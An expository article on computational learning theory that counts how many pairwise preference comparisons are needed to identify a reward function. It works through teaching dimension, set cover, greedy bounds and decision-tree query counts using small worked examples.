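# Teaching dimension and the number of comparisons needed to identify a reward function

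## Writing down the candidate rewards and the comparisons on offer

A reward function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. An outcome may be a state of the world, a piece of text, or a trajectory, which is a sequence of observations and actions. Reward functions are used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) tries out different behaviours and moves towards the one that earns the most reward. The agent needs a suitable reward function to behave usefully. One way to provide it is to state, for some pairs of outcomes, which of the two is better. A pair together with its answer is called a comparison.

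Suppose the machine starts with a list of reward functions, one of which is correct. Each comparison can rule some of them out, and after enough comparisons only one may remain. The question of how many are enough belongs to computational learning theory, the mathematical study of how much a learner can infer from a given number of examples. The number depends on the list and the available pairs, and it depends heavily on who picks the pairs.

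### Why machines learn rewards from comparisons

Reward functions are hard to write. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. Its reward must be computed from its sensor readings, and a simple formula that roughly captures the task often leads to behaviour that scores well without doing what people want. A person could demonstrate the task instead, but not if the robot has many joints and a nonhuman shape. Recognising good behaviour on a screen is easier than writing a reward or demonstrating the task. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) similarly distinguishes explicit values, which a person can write down as a function, from implicit values, which can be seen only in how the person answers preference questions or acts.

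In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, people compared pairs of clips one or two seconds long and took three to five seconds on average to answer. With 700 answers, agents in eight simulated robotics tasks came close to agents trained on the true reward. With 5,500 answers, results on Atari games were more mixed. A simulated robot learned to do backflips, a task with no ready-made reward function, from 900 answers in less than an hour. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post on the same work, reports that a backflip reward the researchers spent two hours writing by hand produced a less elegant flip.

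Christiano and colleagues asked people which of two options was better, rather than how good each one was, because they found that people give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. Comparisons also worked much better than scores on the robotics tasks when a program supplied both without error, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. On Atari, neither was consistently better. Developers of language models also chose comparisons. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it, a labeller picks the better of two responses, and the developers then fit a reward model, a reward function that predicts such choices. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) calls the collection of this data a critical bottleneck, which is a practical reason to work out how many comparisons are needed before hiring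 the labellers.

A single comparison carries little information, as *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) also points out. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured this in a small simulated environment in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*. With a budget of five pieces of feedback, demonstrations left fewer candidate rewards than comparisons did, because one demonstration implies that the demonstrated behaviour is at least as good as many alternatives. With unlimited feedback, comparisons narrowed the candidates most. The same work treats demonstrations, corrections and emergency stops as comparisons, provided the person makes no errors. A method for counting comparisons can therefore be applied to these kinds of feedback too, though a single demonstration may count as many comparisons.

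### Candidate class, menu and answer table

Counting the comparisons needed to identify a reward function starts with two lists. The *candidate class*, which learning theorists call the hypothesis class or concept class, is a finite set of reward functions that includes the true one. The *menu* is the set of pairs available for comparison. Eight outcomes make 28 possible pairs, but the menu may be much shorter. Christiano and colleagues, for example, could only show pairs of clips of things the agent had actually done. In *An Overview of Machine Teaching*, Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018) distinguish pool-based teaching, where the teacher chooses from a finite set of existing items, from constructive teaching, where the teacher can make up any item. Choosing comparisons from a menu is pool-based, and a count that holds for one menu may fail for another.

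The two lists determine the *answer table*, which has one row per candidate and one column per pair. Each cell contains whichever outcome in the pair has the higher reward under that candidate. (If the outcomes are trajectories, the reward of each is the sum of the rewards of its steps.) Each row is then a function from pairs to one of two answers. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025) explicitly turns every reward function into a classifier that takes a pair and returns 0 or 1. This lets us apply the older theory of teaching classifiers to rewards.

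The description of the problem should say how ties are handled, because this can change the number of comparisons needed. The classifier just mentioned returns 0 whenever the first outcome is at least as good as the second, so a tie goes to the first outcome. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) allows a third value, a star, for undefined comparisons. The people who judged clips for Christiano and colleagues could answer "equally good", which the researchers recorded as half a vote for each clip, or decline to compare, in which case the researchers dropped the pair.

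Now the elimination can begin. The *version space* is the set of candidates that agree with every comparison seen so far. For a candidate class C and a set of comparisons D,

$$V(D) = \{R \in C : R \text{ agrees with every comparison in } D\}.$$

Before any comparison, V is the whole class. Each answer removes the rows whose entry in that comparison's column differs from the answer. The order of the comparisons doesn't affect which rows remain, and repeating a comparison removes nothing more.

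The true reward is *identified* when one row remains. *On the Complexity of Teaching* (Goldman and Kearns, 1992) introduced the teaching dimension, which here is the number of comparisons that the hardest candidate needs when a teacher picks the comparisons well. The paper applies the same standard of identification to concepts in general: the target must be the only member of the class consistent with the examples. This standard is stricter than some uses require. In a worked case in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020), a robot shows a person two trajectories, and the person picks the one that puts efficiency ahead of distance from a table. Combined with earlier feedback, that choice leaves a small set of possible rewards, which all lead to equally good behaviour in the example's four environments, so the robot doesn't need to narrow the set further.

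Two candidates with identical rows count as one, since no pair on offer distinguishes them, and it helps to merge such duplicates before counting. In *Learning Binary Relations and Total Orders*, Goldman, Rivest and Schapire (1993) call two rows the same type if they agree in all columns. With a finite number m of pairs and no ties, there are at most 2^m different rows, so merging reduces even an infinite collection of reward functions to a finite table.

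### An example with five rewards

There are eight outcomes, a1 to a4 and b1 to b4. Under the candidate R0, every a is worth 1 and every b is worth 0. Each of the candidates R1 to R4 differs from R0 only in that Ri makes ai worth 0 and bi worth 5.

| Candidate | a1 | a2 | a3 | a4 | b1 | b2 | b3 | b4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| R1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
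| R2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| R3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| R4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Suppose there are four situations, each with a standard course a and an alternative b. Under R0, a is always right. Under each of the other candidate rewards, b is right in exactly one situation, and the choice there matters a lot.

The menu holds four pairs: a1 against b1, a2 against b2, a3 against b3, a4 against b4. The answer table is as follows.

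| Candidate | a1 or b1 | a2 or b2 | a3 or b3 | a4 or b4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | a1 | a2 | a3 | a4 |
| R1 | **b1** | a2 | a3 | a4 |
| R2 | a1 | **b2** | a3 | a4 |
| R3 | a1 | a2 | **b3** | a4 |
| R4 | a1 | a2 | a3 | **b4** |

Goldman and Kearns use a class with this pattern for any number of columns. One row has the same answer in every column, and for each column there is another row that reverses only that column's answer.

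Suppose the true reward is R3 and the first comparison is a1 against b1. The answer is a1, which rules out R1 and leaves four candidates. If the next comparison is a3 against b3, the answer is b3, which rules out R0, R2 and R4 and leaves only R3. Any b answer identifies the reward in this way, whereas an a answer rules out just one candidate.

The fives do not appear in the answer table, which records only which option in each pair has the higher reward. R1's row would be the same if b1 were worth 2, and R0's row would be the same if every a were worth 10 and every b were worth 3. Identifying R1 from these comparisons therefore shows which pair is the exception, but not how large the reward difference in that pair is.

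If we added the pair a1 against a2 to the four-pair menu and allowed the answer "equal", that comparison alone would rule out both R1 and R2 when R0 is the true reward. Both outcomes are worth 1 under R0, so they tie, while a2 is better under R1 and a1 is better under R2. Each comparison on the original menu rules out only one of R1 and R2.

The candidate class matters just as much. Four columns allow 16 rows, and the example uses five. If all 16 were candidates, one column's answer would give no information about the other three, so identifying any reward would take all four comparisons, whoever picked them. Any saving in the example comes from knowing beforehand that the other 11 rows are impossible.

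### Who picks the pairs

Pairs can be drawn at random, picked by the learner, or picked by a teacher who knows the target. The teacher controls only the choice of pairs and cannot falsify an answer. The learner does not know the target, but it picks one pair at a time and sees each answer before picking the next.

If R3 is again the true reward, a teacher can identify it with one comparison, a3 against b3. No other pair can replace this one, because R0 and R3 agree on the other three. A learner that works through the menu from left to right needs three comparisons. If pairs are drawn uniformly at random with replacement, it takes four draws on average to get a3 against b3.

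The gap can be far wider. Zhu and colleagues consider a learner that has to find a threshold between 0 and 1 to within 0.001, where points at or above the threshold are positive and points below it are negative. If n points are drawn at random, they lie about 1/n apart, so the learner needs on the order of 1,000 of them. A learner that picks its own points can halve the remaining interval each time and needs about 10. A teacher needs only two points, one just below the threshold and one just above, and would still need two if the permitted error were a millionth.

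For reward functions, the teacher's advantage is sometimes more modest. In *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, Mirenzi and Admoni (2026) simulated learners of rewards that are weighted sums of 10 to 30 features. To reach a fixed level of agreement with the true reward, a learner needed about 1.6 comparisons per feature when it chose its own pairs, and about 0.8 when the pairs came from a teacher who knew both the true reward and the learner's current state. They explain that a learner choosing its own pairs doesn't know the answers in advance, so under any selection rule it gains at most one bit per answer on average, where one bit is the information in an answer that halves the possibilities. A teacher who knows the answers can look for a pair whose answer removes more than half.

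Published bounds do not always count the same thing. Goldman and colleagues study the same three ways of choosing, plus an adversary who tries to make learning hard, but they count the learner's wrong predictions as it fills in a table with n rows, m columns and k row types. A learner that picks the order of the cells can make at most km + (n − k)⌊log₂ k⌋ mistakes. With a helpful teacher, the bound is km + (n − k)(k − 1). For ten rows of four types, that is 12 mistakes on top of km for the learner's order and 18 for the teacher's. The teacher's bound is higher because it has to cover every learner that stays consistent with what it has seen, while the first bound is for one well-designed algorithm. This reversal cannot happen for the number of comparisons needed to identify a reward, since a teacher can always show the pairs that the learner would have asked about.

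### Assumptions in force

Three assumptions hold until a later section lifts them. The first is that the true reward is among the candidates. If it isn't, the learner may not notice. Suppose the true reward in the example reverses the first two answers, and the learner starts by comparing a1 with b1. The answer b1 leaves only R1, so a learner that stops there settles on a wrong reward. Only the second pair would expose the problem, because its answer would empty the version space.

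Answers in this setup are also free of error, unlike real ones. Christiano and colleagues allowed for a 10% chance that a person answers at random. Under strict elimination, a single wrong answer permanently eliminates the true reward.

Finally, the learner is *literal*, meaning that it uses the answers but infers nothing from the choice of pairs. When shown that a1 beats b1, it rules out R1 and keeps the other four candidates, even if it could have reasoned that a teacher whose target was R2 would have picked a more informative pair. Goldman and Kearns similarly require the examples to lead any consistent learner to the target, and they explain why. Without a rule like this, the teacher and learner could agree in advance that the first pair stands for R1, the second for R2 and so on, and the choice of pair would then reveal the target whatever the answer was.

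## Computing the teaching dimension of a finite class

A *teaching set* for a candidate reward is a set of comparisons that agrees with this candidate and no other. Some candidates have small teaching sets and others need large ones. The *teaching dimension* of a class C is the size of the smallest teaching set for the candidate that is hardest to teach:

$$\mathrm{TD}(C) = \max_{R \in C}\ \min\{|D| : V(D) = \{R\}\}.$$

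We take the minimum over teaching sets because the teacher knows R and can pick the pairs that suit it, so different targets can have entirely different teaching sets. We take the maximum over targets because the planner doesn't know which candidate is true and wants enough comparisons for any of them. A fixed questionnaire, which uses the same pairs for every target, is a stricter requirement. Even then, |C| − 1 well-chosen pairs are always enough, by a 1972 theorem of J. A. Bondy that Jukna proves in *Extremal Combinatorics*.

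Goldman and Kearns exclude prearranged codes by requiring a teaching set to work for every consistent learner. This rule also helps in practice, because the planner doesn't need to know how the learner chooses among the remaining candidates. Goldman and Kearns also report a variant by Jeffrey Jackson and Andrew Tomkins, in which the teacher tailors the examples to one particular learner. With safeguards against codes in place, that teacher still had to eliminate every candidate but one.

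Published counts also appear under other names. In combinatorics, a teaching set is called a witness set, as in *Witness sets for families of binary vectors* by Kushilevitz, Linial and colleagues. The size of the smallest teaching set is also called the "specification number".

### Rankings, where the idea began

The teaching dimension grew out of a problem about comparisons. Goldman and colleagues studied a learner that has to discover a total order (a ranking without ties) by predicting which of two items ranks higher. They illustrated this with a gambler who bets on every game of a basketball tournament in which the higher-ranked team always wins, and they counted the wrong bets. Goldman and Kearns then pointed out that when a teacher picks the order of the games, the worst-case number of wrong bets equals the teaching dimension, because some consistent learner can still get the next game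 wrong until only one ranking is left.

For m items, the teaching dimension is m − 1. Suppose the true ranking is x₁, x₂, …, xₘ from best to worst. The teacher shows the comparison of x₁ with x₂, then x₂ with x₃, and so on down the list. These m − 1 answers determine the order of every other pair, because if x₁ beats x₂ and x₂ beats x₃, then x₁ beats x₃.

No smaller set works. Swapping two neighbours in the true ranking produces another legitimate ranking, which orders every other pair the same way because no item lies between the two. Only a direct comparison of the neighbours rules it out, so the teacher has to show all m − 1 pairs of neighbours.

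Ten items can be ranked in 3,628,800 ways and make 45 pairs, and nine comparisons can identify any one ranking. If a reward function gives ten outcomes ten different values, nine comparisons therefore determine their order, but not the size of the gaps between the values. The menu must still contain all 45 pairs, because any two items are neighbours in some rankings, and those rankings can't be taught if that pair is missing.

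Goldman and Kearns worked out several other classes by hand, and one of them translates easily into rewards. Suppose a machine has two settings with 20 levels each, and a person finds a certain range of each setting acceptable. The reward is 1 if both settings are in range and 0 otherwise. The menu compares each of the 400 combinations with a reference outcome worth one half. Each setting has 210 possible ranges, so there are 44,100 candidate rewards. Six comparisons are enough to identify any of them. Two show that opposite corners of the acceptable rectangle beat the reference, which rules out smaller rectangles. The other four show that the points just outside those corners lose to it, which rules out larger ones. With d settings the teaching dimension is 2 + 2d, and it doesn't grow if each setting has a thousand levels.

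### Turning the answer table into a covering problem

Most lists of candidates have no such structure, so the planner has to work from the answer table, using the following procedure.

1. Choose one row as the target. The other rows are its rivals.
2. For each pair on the menu, list the rivals whose answer differs from the target's. The pair *covers* these rivals, because showing it rules them out.
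3. Find the smallest number of pairs that together cover every rival.
4. Repeat this for every row. The largest result is the teaching dimension.

Step 3 is the *set cover* problem, the problem of finding the fewest sets in a collection that together contain every object. Goldman and Kearns prove that finding a smallest teaching set is equivalent to set cover, with |C| − 1 objects to cover and one set for each pair. It is therefore NP-hard. No known algorithm solves every instance in time polynomial in the size of the table, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

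This matters less for small tables. A menu of 28 pairs has 20,475 subsets of four pairs, which a computer can check quickly. Looking for forced pairs first also helps. If only one pair covers some rival, that pair belongs to every teaching set. In the ranking proof above, ten items give 886,163,135 subsets of nine pairs, but the swaps of neighbours force all nine pairs without a search.

Large classes are usually given by a formula because their tables are too large to write out. Goldman and Kearns asked whether the problem is also hard for natural classes with short descriptions. Servedio (2001), in *On the Limits of Efficient Teachability*, showed that it is. Even computing the size of the smallest teaching set is NP-hard for the class in which each candidate accepts the points on the chosen sides of two planes.

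### The greedy algorithm

The usual way around this difficulty is the greedy algorithm. It repeatedly picks the pair that covers the most remaining rivals and crosses those rivals off, until none remain. The following example has a target T, six rivals U to Z, and four pairs.

| Pair | Rivals it covers |
|---|---|
| Pair 1 | U, V, W, X |
| Pair 2 | U, V, Y |
| Pair 3 | W, X, Z |
| Pair 4 | V, X |

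The algorithm starts with pair 1, which covers four rivals and leaves Y and Z. Pair 2 covers Y and pair 3 covers Z, so the algorithm takes both and finishes with three comparisons. But pairs 2 and 3 together cover all six rivals, so the minimum is two. The algorithm would have found this minimum if it had looked for forced pairs, since only pair 2 covers Y and only pair 3 covers Z.

The greedy count is at most H(d) times the minimum, by the guarantee in algnotes' *Set Cover / greedy algorithm*. Here d is the largest number of rivals that any one pair covers, and H(d) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/d, or roughly 0.58 + ln d. In the example, d is 4 and H(4) is about 2.08. If d were 1,000, the factor would be about 7.5.

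The guarantee also gives a lower bound on the minimum. If the greedy count is three and the factor is 2.08, the minimum is at least 1.44, and therefore at least two. When a table is too large to search, a planner can reasonably report a range from the greedy count divided by H(d) to the greedy count itself.

Chvatal's *A Greedy Heuristic for the Set-Covering Problem* showed that the logarithmic guarantee also holds when comparisons have different weights, such as the time a labeller takes to judge each pair. The algorithm then picks the pair that covers the most remaining rivals per unit of weight. A much better efficient algorithm is unlikely to exist, because Feige's *A Threshold of ln n for Approximating Set Cover* proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a factor noticeably below ln n for n objects, unless all problems in the class NP have algorithms only slightly slower than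 polynomial.

*Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses greedy covering to choose demonstrations that teach a reward. Each demonstrated action shows that it is at least as good as every alternative in that state, and the teacher adds demonstrations until they imply all the constraints that the complete optimal behaviour would imply. The paper gives the algorithm a guarantee of 1 − 1/e, about 63%, relative to the minimum number of demonstrations. This seems to confuse two problems. The 63% figure is the standard guarantee for covering as many objects as possible with a fixed number of sets, whereas the general guarantee for the number of sets needed to cover everything is logarithmic. A planner who relied on the 63% figure could be overconfident in a greedy count.

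### The five rewards, with and without a bundle

In the example with candidates R0 to R4 and the four pairs a1 against b1 to a4 against b4, the forced pairs are enough to identify any target. If the target is R0, the first pair covers only R1, the second only R2, and so on. Each pair is the only one that covers its rival, so R0 needs all four comparisons. If the target is one of the others, the pair in which it makes its exception covers all four rivals, so one comparison is enough.

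| Target | Smallest teaching set | Size |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | all four pairs | 4 |
| R1 | a1 against b1 | 1 |
| R2 | a2 against b2 | 1 |
| R3 | a3 against b3 | 1 |
| R4 | a4 against b4 | 1 |

The teaching dimension is 4, and the average over the five candidates is 1.6. R0 needs four comparisons because it has no exceptions, so the teacher has to show for each situation separately that no exception occurs there. Goldman and Kearns list this as a weakness of their definition, noting that some targets that seem easy to teach become extremely hard when every consistent learner has to succeed.

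The shorter list has an average of 1.6, compared with 4 for the class of all 16 possible rows, but the worst case is the same.

The menu has a larger effect. Suppose the teacher may also compare all four a's with all four b's, and a bundle is worth the sum of its parts. Under R0 the a's are worth 4 and the b's are worth 0, so the a's win. Under R1 the a's are worth 3 and the b's are worth 5, so the b's win, and the same holds for R2, R3 and R4. If the target is R0, this one comparison rules out the other four candidates. Each of those candidates already had a one-comparison teaching set, so adding this comparison to the menu lowers the teaching dimension from 4 to 1.

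Whether this works depends on the sizes of the rewards, which had no effect on the original answer table. If the exceptional b were worth only 2, the a's would win the bundled comparison by 3 to 2 under R1 to R4 and by 4 to 0 under R0. Every candidate would give the same answer, so the comparison would cover none of them. Smaller bundles would still help. If a1 and a2 are compared with b1 and b2, the b's win by 2 to 1 under R1 and R2, while the a's win by 2 to 0 under the other three candidates. This comparison and a similar one for the third and fourth situations are enough to teach R0. In general, a bundle of k situations exposes an exception only if the exceptional b is worth more than k − 1.

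Bundles are also harder for the person answering, who has to add up eight outcomes, including one large gain that may be easy to miss, instead of comparing two. Each comparison still counts as one unit, so a planner who adds bundles should count each bundle comparison as more than one unit in the greedy algorithm.

Adding a pair to the menu can't make any listed candidate harder to teach, since the old teaching sets still work, but it can separate candidates that used to have identical rows. For example, a version of R1 in which b1 is worth 2 has the same answers as the original R1 on the four-pair menu but a different answer on the full bundle. If both versions are possible, the planner has to put both back on the list and recompute the teaching dimension.

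### Bounds that need no search

The simplest check on a computed teaching dimension is that it cannot exceed |C| − 1. Each rival differs from the target on at least one pair, so the teacher can rule out every rival by showing one such pair for each. The five-reward example reaches this limit, with a teaching dimension of 4.

Goldman and Kearns proved that if the teaching dimension of a class reaches the limit of |C| − 1, removing one candidate brings it down to 1. Let f be the hardest candidate and let T be its smallest teaching set, which contains |C| − 1 pairs. Every pair in T must cover some rival that no other pair in T covers, because otherwise the teacher could leave it out. T has as many pairs as f has rivals, so each pair covers exactly one rival. Now remove f and take any remaining candidate g as the target. Let x be the pair in T that covers g. On x, g disagrees with f, and all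 the other remaining candidates agree with f. The single comparison x therefore separates g from all of them.

In the general version of the theorem, if the teaching dimension is at least |C| − k, removing a particular candidate brings it down to k or less. With 100 candidates and a teaching dimension of 97, for example, removing the right one leaves a class with a teaching dimension of at most three comparisons. A planner who finds a teaching dimension close to the number of candidates should identify the candidate responsible and check whether it belongs on the list. Recursive teaching uses the same effect without removing any candidates, by having the learner expect the easy ones to be taught first.

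A lower bound follows from the number of candidates and the size of the menu alone. Suppose the menu has n pairs and every candidate has a teaching set of k pairs. There are C(n, k) ways to choose k pairs, where C(n, k) is the binomial coefficient, and 2^k ways to answer them. Two candidates can't share both the pairs and the answers, since the set would then fail to tell them apart. So there are at most

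$$2^k \binom{n}{k}$$

candidates, and if the class has more, its teaching dimension is greater than k. Jukna gives this argument. With 1,000 distinct candidates and 20 pairs, two comparisons allow only 4 × 190 = 760 combinations, so at least one candidate needs three or more.

The bound can be well below the actual teaching dimension. For rankings of ten items, four comparisons allow 16 × 148,995 = 2,383,920 combinations, which is fewer than the 3,628,800 rankings. The bound is therefore five comparisons, while the teaching dimension is nine. For the acceptable rectangles, the bound is two and the teaching dimension is six. The bound is best used to reject a budget that is obviously too small.

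The easiest candidate to teach always has a teaching set of at most log₂|C| comparisons. A candidate that meets this bound can be found by picking any pair on which the remaining candidates disagree, keeping the candidates that give the rarer answer, and repeating until one is left. Each step removes at least half of the remaining candidates. *Lower Bounds for Greedy Teaching Set Constructions* (Compton, Pabbaraju and Zhivotovskiy, 2025) studies a greedy version, which at each step chooses the pair and the answer that leave the fewest candidates. It constructs classes for which this version still produces teaching sets of logarithmic size, although much smaller ones exist. The greedy version is easy to confuse with greedy set cover, which builds a teaching set for a candidate chosen in advance. Here the target is whichever candidate is left at the end, so the size of its teaching set can't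 be used as a budget for the other candidates.

### Why the VC dimension is no substitute

The best-known measure of a class in learning theory is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of pairs on which the candidates produce every possible combination of answers. It governs how many randomly drawn examples a learner needs to get most answers right. Goldman and Kearns show that it can be larger or smaller than the teaching dimension, so a planner cannot rely on it as an estimate.

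In the five-reward example, the VC dimension is 1. For it to be 2, the candidates would have to give all four combinations of answers on some set of two pairs, including b on both, and no candidate answers b twice. The teaching dimension is 4. With 1,000 situations instead of four, the teaching dimension would be 1,000 and the VC dimension would still be 1. Adding the bundle to the menu lowers the teaching dimension to 1 and leaves the VC dimension at 1.

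The teaching dimension can also be smaller than the VC dimension. One example has 16 candidates and 20 pairs. On each of the first 16 pairs, a different candidate is the only one whose answer is b. The answers on the last four pairs encode the candidate's number in binary. All 16 combinations of answers occur on those four pairs, so the VC dimension is 4, but the teacher needs only one comparison, the pair on which only the target's answer is b.

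The two measures respond to different features of the table. A candidate is hard to teach if it has many close rivals that differ from it in different places. The VC dimension is high if some part of the table contains every combination of answers, and this may have nothing to do with how close the rivals are. Goldman and Kearns do prove one link, with d for the VC dimension:

$$\mathrm{TD}(C) \le d + |C| - 2^d.$$

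For the five rewards, this gives 1 + 5 − 2 = 4, which is exact. For a class of 1,000 candidates with a VC dimension of 3, it gives 995, which is of little use.

### When the average is the better figure

If a single candidate makes the teaching dimension large, the average may describe the class better. In *DNF are Teachable in the Average Case*, Lee, Servedio and Wan define the average teaching dimension as the mean size of each candidate's smallest teaching set. They motivate it with a class that has the same pattern as the five rewards. For n situations instead of four, Jukna gives the average as 2n/(n + 1), which is below 2 for every n.

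Lee and colleagues found the same gap in much richer classes. In one, there are 200 yes-or-no features, and each rule accepts any outcome that has all the features in at least one of up to three groups. Their bounds imply that the hardest of these rules needs at least 10,000 examples, while the average is at most 615. Nearly all the rules in the class use three groups, and those are easy to teach. The hard ones use fewer, because the teacher then has to prove that no further group exists. R0 is hard to teach for the same reason.

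Kushilevitz and colleagues proved that the average number of comparisons grows at most with the square root of the number of candidates. In Jukna's version, the average is at most 2√|C| for any table, so 100 candidates need at most 20 comparisons on average. Jukna also shows that, for any t up to |C|, at most t candidates need t + |C|/t − 2 comparisons or more. Of 100 candidates, at most ten can need 18 or more, and at most two can need 50 or more. Some classes have a high average. One that Jukna builds from the points and lines of a finite geometry can have 1,986 candidates and an average of 17.5.

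These averages give every candidate the same weight, which may not match the planner's expectations. R0 is the reward under which the standard course is always right, and a planner might well consider it the most likely. If R0 has a probability of 80% and the other four share the rest, the expected number of comparisons is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 1 = 3.4, more than twice the plain average. The average is safe to use as a budget only if the weights are realistic and occasionally exceeding it is acceptable.

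### How a count goes wrong

The most damaging mistake is to forget a candidate. Suppose the planner lists R1 to R4 but leaves out R0, perhaps because a reward with no exception seemed too simple to include. Each of the four needs one comparison, so the computed teaching dimension is 1. With R0 on the list, it is 4. One omission can hide nearly all of the teaching dimension, which is the theorem about the troublesome candidate in reverse.

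If the list of candidate reward functions is incomplete, the count of comparisons is either right or too low. A teaching set must rule out every other candidate, so adding a candidate can never make the smallest set smaller. Each omitted candidate adds at most one comparison for any candidate already on the list, though the omitted candidate may itself need far more.

A learner that stops as soon as one candidate is left may not notice the omission. It can check for one by making a few comparisons beyond the teaching set, because the last candidate predicts the answer to every remaining pair on the menu. For example, if R0 is true but missing from the list, the answers a1, a2 and a3 leave only R4, which wrongly predicts b4 for the fourth pair. If the answers are free of error, one wrong prediction shows that the list was incomplete. Correct predictions are weaker evidence that the list is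 complete, because a missing candidate may differ from the last one only on untested pairs.

The planner can detect whether a menu lacks the comparisons needed to distinguish the candidates before any questions are answered. If a4 against b4 is missing, R0 and R4 have identical rows. When the planner lists the rivals for the target R0, no pair covers R4, so the greedy algorithm stops with R4 still on the list. Neither R0 nor R4 has a teaching set in this case.

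This warning disappears if the planner merges identical rows first and doesn't record the merge. The merged table has four rows, and its teaching dimension is 3. The drop from 4 to 3 isn't an improvement, because three comparisons now identify only "R0 or R4". The planner should record every merge and check whether the merged candidates would lead to the same behaviour where it matters. If they wouldn't, as in this case, the menu needs another pair.

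For a robot or a simulated agent, the available comparisons depend on the environment, because people can only compare trajectories that are possible there. Larian and colleagues show that even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave several rewards indistinguishable. Their teaching algorithm therefore applies greedy covering twice, first to pick environments that expose different constraints on the reward, and then to pick feedback within them that takes little effort to give. With the same feedback budget, agents taught this way lost less reward in new environments than agents whose teacher spread the feedback evenly.

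## Estimating the count when the learner or chance picks the pairs

A teacher can use different pairs for each target, but a learner needs one plan that works for every candidate. The plan is a *binary decision tree* that gives the first pair to ask about, then the next pair after each possible answer, until one candidate is left. Each branching point holds a pair, each branch is an answer, and each leaf, where a path ends, holds a candidate. The depth of the tree is the number of questions on its longest path. The *learner-chosen count*, L(C), is the depth of the shallowest tree for the class C. Learning theorists call it the membership query complexity.

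In the five-reward example, a learner that asks about the four pairs from left to right identifies R1 after one question, R2 after two, R3 after three, and R4 or R0 after four. The worst case is 4 questions, and the average over the five candidates is 14/5 = 2.8, compared with 1.6 for a teacher. No other order does better, because each pair separates just one remaining candidate from the rest.

### Two lower bounds on the depth

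Counting leaves gives the first bound. A tree of depth k has at most 2^k leaves, and each candidate must have its own leaf, so the depth is at least log₂|C|. Identifying one of five candidates takes at least three questions, because two questions give only four leaves.

Goldman and Kearns give the second bound. Take any candidate R and follow the path to its leaf. The questions and answers on this path leave only R, so they form a teaching set for R, and the path is at least as long as R's smallest teaching set. Applied to the candidate that is hardest to teach, this shows that the depth is at least the teaching dimension. There is also a simple upper limit. The learner never has to ask about a pair on which all the remaining candidates agree, so each answer removes at least one candidate. Together,

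$$\max(\log_2|C|,\ \mathrm{TD}(C)) \le L(C) \le |C| - 1.$$

Either lower bound can be larger. If the five-reward example had 1,000 situations instead of four, there would be 1,001 candidates. Counting leaves would give a bound of 10 questions, but the teaching dimension would be 1,000, so the learner would need 1,000.

For rankings, a learner who picks the comparisons needs more of them than a teacher does. A teacher can convey any ranking of ten items with nine comparisons. The learner needs at least 22 in the worst case, because there are 3,628,800 possible rankings and log₂ of this number is about 21.8. One simple method takes at most 25. The learner inserts the items one by one into a ranked list, finding each item's place by repeatedly comparing it with the middle item of the part where it could still belong. Merge insertion, a more elaborate sorting method, takes at most 22.

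A teacher can also have an advantage because a single pair identifies the target. In the earlier class of 16 candidates and 20 pairs, the teacher needs only the pair among the first 16 on which the target alone answers b. The learner doesn't know which pair that is, so it asks about the last four, whose answers give the candidate's number in binary. This matches the bound of log₂ 16 = 4.

### Splitting the candidates evenly

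The *halving strategy* is the usual way to build a tree. For every pair on the menu, the learner counts how many remaining candidates give each answer. It then asks about the pair that splits them most evenly. If every split were exactly even, log₂|C| questions would be enough.

In the five-reward example, a bundle can split the candidates more evenly than any single pair can. Suppose the menu also has the bundle of the first two situations, in which the b's win only under R1 and R2. If the b's win, comparing a1 with b1 decides between R1 and R2. If the a's win, the learner asks about a3 against b3. An answer of b3 identifies R3, and an answer of a3 leaves R0 and R4, which a third question separates. Identifying R1, R2 or R3 therefore takes two questions, and identifying R0 or R4 takes three, so the worst case is 3 and the average is 12/5 = 2.4. Any binary tree with five leaves has at least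 this depth and this average leaf depth, so adding more questions to the menu could not lower either number.

For a small table, a computer can find the shallowest tree exactly. The count for a version space V with more than one candidate is

$$L(V) = 1 + \min_x \max(L(V_{x,a}),\ L(V_{x,b})),$$

where V_{x,a} and V_{x,b} are the candidates left after each answer to pair x. The computer only needs to consider pairs on which the candidates in V disagree. The number of version spaces to work through can grow very quickly with the size of the table, and the general problem is NP-hard, as Hyafil and Rivest proved in 1976.

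Bshouty and Makhoul (2018), in *On Polynomial time Constructions of Minimum Height Decision Tree*, credit Moshkov with showing that the halving strategy's depth is at most ln|C| times the minimum, a factor of about 6.9 for 1,000 candidates. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a noticeably smaller factor for every table. The proof relies on the hardness of set cover.

Counting the two groups can be difficult when the class is too large to list. After a few comparisons of ten items, for example, the learner would have to count the rankings that remain possible. Goldman and colleagues used a randomised algorithm to estimate such counts. They applied it to a related method, also called halving, in which someone else chooses the pairs. The learner predicts each answer by majority vote among the remaining candidates, so every wrong prediction removes at least half of them. A learner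 that picks its own pairs could use the same estimates to look for one that splits the candidates evenly.

### When no even split exists

An uneven split can still be useful. In *Uniform Characterizations of Polynomial-query Learnabilities*, Hayashi, Matsumoto and colleagues define a good query as one that removes at least a fixed share δ of the candidates, whatever the answer. If the learner can always find a pair that does this, it needs at most ln|C|/δ questions, rounded up. With 1,000 candidates and δ = 0.1, that is 70 questions.

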